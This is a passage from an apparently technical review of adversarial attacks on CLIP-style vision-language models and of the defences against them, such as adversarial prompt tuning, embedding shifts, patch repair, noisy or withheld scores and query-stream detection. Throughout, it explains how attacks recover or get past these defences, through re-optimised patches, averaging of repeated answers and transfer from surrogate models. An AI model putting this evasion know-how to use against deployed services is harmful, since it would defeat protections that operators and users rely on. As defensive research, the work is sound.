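The tests use CLIP ViT-B/32 and eleven datasets, including images of everyday objects, textures, pets, aircraft and food, as well as satellite images. Training uses 16 images per class. Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the model still classifies correctly after a 100-step PGD attack, again with a limit of 1/255. The table compares ER-APT with FAP, the strongest earlier method, which also tunes prompts in both encoders.

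| Test | Clean accuracy, FAP | Clean accuracy, ER-APT | Robust accuracy, FAP | Robust accuracy, ER-APT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classes used in training | 70.52% | 71.76% | 38.05% | 41.81% |
| New classes from the same datasets | 49.58% | 53.88% | 21.86% | 26.29% |
| All datasets after training on ImageNet | 47.76% | 49.39% | 24.23% | 25.54% |

When training covered all classes of each dataset, ER-APT's average lead in robust accuracy was 1.61 points. Which prompts a method tuned made a much larger difference in that test. Two methods that tune only text prompts reached 6.42% and 2.04%, one that tunes only image prompts reached 14.28%, and AdvMaPLe, which tunes both but doesn't use evolution, reached 32.98%.

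Training for robustness also lowers accuracy on clean images. Without tuning, CLIP averages 61.91% on clean images and 4.26% under attack. After ER-APT training on ImageNet, clean accuracy is 12.5 points lower, and on satellite images it falls from 45.20% to 16.73%, not far above the 10% expected from guessing among ten classes. In return, the model resists perturbations one sixteenth the size of those that M-Attack uses. The tests don't include patch or scattered-pixel attacks, which can change a few values by much more.

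Jia and colleagues also report a lead of 3.29 points under AutoAttack, a standard collection of attacks that includes Square Attack. These figures are hard to trust because AutoAttack should be at least as strong as PGD, but FAP's accuracy on ImageNet is 41.87% under AutoAttack and 22.90% under PGD at the same limit.

On four datasets, ER-APT took 27 to 55 minutes to train, 1.42 to 1.68 times as long as FAP, which took 19 to 35. The increase is modest given that ER-APT computes 18 gradients per photo instead of two, so the processor presumably handled the nine candidates together.

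### Diversity or stronger attacks?

Jia and colleagues credit the gain mainly to diversity. But the algorithm selects candidates for high loss without rewarding difference, and its large steps tend to make them alike. Suppose a pixel value starts at −0.6 of the limit in one candidate and +0.3 in another, and both gradients stay positive. The first step moves the values to 0.4 and 1, and the second puts both at 1. After two steps, the candidates differ mainly where their gradients differ in sign.

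Removing the evolutionary part of ER-APT lowered performance more than removing the changing loss weights. This may be because it removed several things at once, since ER-APT starts from nine points, keeps the strongest results and trains on three altered versions of each photo. On the object dataset Caltech101, robust accuracy was 69.07% with six candidates, 70.53% with nine and 70.63% with fifteen. These results don't identify the cause either, because extra candidates should help whether or not evolution itself is responsible for the gain.

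The images may not account for all of the lead over FAP, which averages 1.61 points. Changing how sharply the loss weights respond moved robust accuracy on the texture dataset by 1.40 points, from 30.63% to 32.03%.

Nine independent PGD runs per photo would make a good control, as with CoEvoAttack. Training on the strongest result would test the effect of attack strength, and training on three random results would test the effect of variety. If breeding matters, ER-APT should outperform both. Until someone runs this test, stronger attacks and extra training images seem more likely explanations than diversity, because the loop can create so little diversity.

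Dong and colleagues list related methods that evolve other parts of training. EMO-GAT evolves the choice of adversarial images, and TRG-ASO evolves the settings of the PGD attack during training. Dong and colleagues also complain that studies of evolutionary attacks often vary several components together, which obscures what evolution contributes. This criticism applies equally to ER-APT.

### Countermeasures to CLIPMasterPrints

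Freiberger and colleagues tested three defences against images that match many captions at once. The most successful one is the embedding shift described earlier, which halves the modality gap. If Δ is the mean image embedding minus the mean caption embedding, each image embedding z and caption embedding u becomes:

z′ = z − 0.25·Δ and u′ = u + 0.25·Δ

They chose 0.25 to preserve as much of the model's ordinary accuracy as possible. In the simplified model of the gap, the shift raises a correct photo's similarity to its caption from 0.30 to about 0.76 and lowers a meaningless image's similarity from 0.59 to about 0.34, so the correct photo ranks first.

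The table shows the share of 1,250 real photos that each fooling image outscored on its 25 target classes:

| How the image was made | Old image, original model | Old image, shifted model | New image, shifted model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent from noise | 99.92% | 3.20% | 63.20% |
| PGD from a photo | 99.76% | 1.92% | 44.64% |
| CMA-ES on the latent code | 97.92% | 1.28% | 38.64% |

Like the evolved image, the gradient attacks recover after a new search. Gradient descent found an image that outscored 63.20% of photos on the same shifted model, so the 38.64% for CMA-ES understates the remaining weakness.

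A second defence trained CLIP to assign fooling images to an "off-manifold" label. Each training batch included one image of decoded random noise and one fooling image, which CMA-ES updated by one generation per training step. The retrained model gave the original fooling image low scores, but a new one evolved from scratch scored about as high as real photos. Training used a single evolving fooling image, so the model may have learned to reject only that image and similar ones. Nguyen and colleagues had a similar problem when they added fooling images of digits as an extra class.

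The third defence is a separate detector. Freiberger and colleagues fine-tuned VGG19, an ordinary image classifier, on 60,000 images, half of them photos and half fooling images that PGD made from those photos. It classified 99.01% of 10,000 test images correctly. All the fooling images in the test also came from PGD, so this figure doesn't show how well the detector handles evolved ones. PGD leaves fine-grained noise on a recognisable photo, whereas the evolved images are unrecognisable patterns from an image decoder. The detector might flag them because they look unlike photos, or miss them because they lack PGD's noise.

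Even for PGD images, 99.01% accuracy could be too low for a large collection. If one upload in 10,000 is a fooling image and the detector makes errors at the same rate on fooling and ordinary images, a million uploads would produce about 99 correct alarms and 9,900 false ones. The test also didn't include images optimised to fool CLIP and the detector together.

### The infrared patch under defences

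Hu and colleagues tested UCGP, their curved-grid patch for infrared images, against image repair and adversarial training. Image repair tries to restore the area under the patch before the model processes the image. It reduced the patch's success rate on OpenAI CLIP from 94.33% to 45.33% when the patch's position was unknown, and to 24.67% when the position was supplied. The second result is optimistic for a real system, which would have to find the patch first.

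For adversarial training, the model was fine-tuned on images of people carrying randomly transformed copies of the patch. The original patch then succeeded on only 15.33% of images, but a patch re-optimised against the fine-tuned model succeeded on 78.00%. The training therefore protected mostly against the original patch. The paper doesn't report a similar test of image repair, so its resistance to a new patch is unknown.

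Part of the drop in the attack's success rate to 15.33% may come from a bias towards answering "person" rather than from robustness. The fine-tuning set contained only images labelled as people, which could have made the model favour that answer for any image. The attack succeeds when the model gives another answer, so this bias would lower the success rate. Testing the fine-tuned model's accuracy on images of dogs and cars would show whether this happened.

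### Returning less information

A service can block some of these searches without changing the model by withholding outputs that most users don't need. UCGP needs embeddings to compute fitness, and the CLIPMasterPrints search needs raw similarities, so a service that returned neither would stop both searches in their published form.

Rounding has a milder effect. If a service rounds probabilities to two decimal places, an early candidate that doubles the target's probability from 0.0001 to 0.0002 looks no better than its parent. Returning only a label removes more information. Lee, Fang and Chang (2026), in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality*, note that label-only attacks can need tens of thousands of queries. But DevoPatch works with only labels, and *Ask, Attend, Attack* works with only captions, so withholding scores makes attacks harder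 without ruling them out. Many legitimate users also need confidence scores.

### Adding noise or misleading scores

Random noise makes selection less reliable. Suppose a trial candidate's true score is better than its parent's by 0.01, and the service adds independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 to each score. Differential evolution would then wrongly keep the parent about 36% of the time.

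Byun, Go and Kim (2021), in *On the Effectiveness of Small Input Noise*, add small noise to the input image. They report strong protection against eight attacks on ordinary classifiers, with almost no loss of accuracy. Qin, Fan and colleagues (2021), in *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, show that the protection depends on how large the defender's noise is relative to the changes the attacker makes between queries. Larger noise protects better but lowers accuracy on unattacked images, and fine-tuning the model on noisy images recovers part of that loss. Their result suggests that small input noise would be less effective against attacks that change pixels drastically, such as those that evolve patches of any colour.

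Randomness mainly raises the price of an attack, because an attacker can average repeated answers, as GenAttack did against random input processing.

Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues (2026) try to avoid this weakness in *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion*. Their defence returns the same altered probabilities every time, so averaging gains nothing. For each image, it looks for probabilities p̃ that solve:

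minimise ∇f · ∇f̃, with Σ|pᵢ − p̃ᵢ| ≤ ξ and the same top class

Here f is the true gap between the two highest probabilities, f̃ is the gap in the altered answer, and ξ limits the distortion. A negative product means that an attacker who follows the visible slope increases the true gap. For example, if a candidate narrows the gap from 0.30 to 0.28 but the service reports 0.32, a search that compares scores would reject it. This requires a total distortion of only 0.04.

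They report better protection than earlier defences against four attacks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet classifiers. But their claim that the defence provably slows gradient estimation is too strong. The theorem gives an upper limit on the attacker's distance from a solution after a given number of steps. The defence loosens this limit, but that doesn't prove that the attack takes longer. The defence also leaves the top label correct, so it doesn't reduce the information available to an attack that uses only labels.

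### Detecting streams of similar queries

A search usually submits many slightly different versions of one photo, and a service that stores past queries can detect this pattern. *Blacklight* (2020) computes short fingerprints from pieces of each image and flags a query that shares too many fingerprints with earlier ones. It often detected attacks after a handful of queries, although they needed thousands to succeed. It detected 81% of simulated attacks that followed PGD with perfect gradients, and all of those that followed Carlini and Wagner's method.

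Innocent users also submit similar images, such as consecutive frames from a security camera, so Lee and colleagues add a second check to the similarity test. It examines how the probability of the first image's class changes over a group of similar queries. An attack builds on the model's earlier answers, so successive probabilities tend to be correlated. Lee and colleagues expect the probabilities for camera frames to vary independently.

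For each attack, they mixed the first 50 queries from 20 searches with 7,000 harmless images, including 2,000 camera frames. The table gives averages over five attacks on an ImageNet classifier:

| Detector | Attack queries detected | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Blacklight, standard settings | 91% | 42% |
| Blacklight, tuned on this task | 54% | 0% |
| Two-stage detector | 100% | 6% |

Lee and colleagues define the false-positive rate inconsistently, in one place as the share of harmless queries that the detector flags and in another as the share of flagged queries that are harmless. With 1,000 attack queries in the mixture, a 6% rate would mean about 420 false alarms under the first definition and about 64 under the second.

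Their detector identified attacks within 45 queries on average for ImageNet, far fewer than the 300 candidates in the first generation of Botocan and colleagues' search. But all five attacks improve a single image rather than evolving a population. Candidates within one generation don't depend on each other's scores, so the correlation may take longer to appear. The searches for CLIPMasterPrints and UCGP don't necessarily produce a stream of near-copies, since the first doesn't start from a photo and the second tests patches on many photos. Researchers have also built attacks that get past Blacklight, so a detection rate against standard attacks doesn't predict how well a detector will do against an attacker who knows about it.

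### Images prepared on a surrogate

Restricted answers, noisy scores and query monitoring are defences against attackers who search by querying the target. A transfer attack searches on a surrogate instead and may send the target only the finished image. The service then has no earlier queries to compare it with, and altering the returned probabilities doesn't help because the attacker doesn't need them. Adding noise to the input could still disrupt a fragile perturbation, but M-Attack and its successors optimise images to survive random cropping, which probably makes them less sensitive to small disturbances.

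These defences can still block AttackVLM's optional second stage, which relies on the target's answers. Stopping the adversarial image itself requires a more robust model, or a detector or repair step that works on a single image.

The two kinds of defence could support each other. UCGP recovered only after a new search against the hardened model. If the service kept the hardened weights private and withheld embeddings, the attacker would have to rely on transfer from other models or find another fitness function. Hu and colleagues tested adversarial training only against an attacker with full access to the embeddings, so the combination is still untested.
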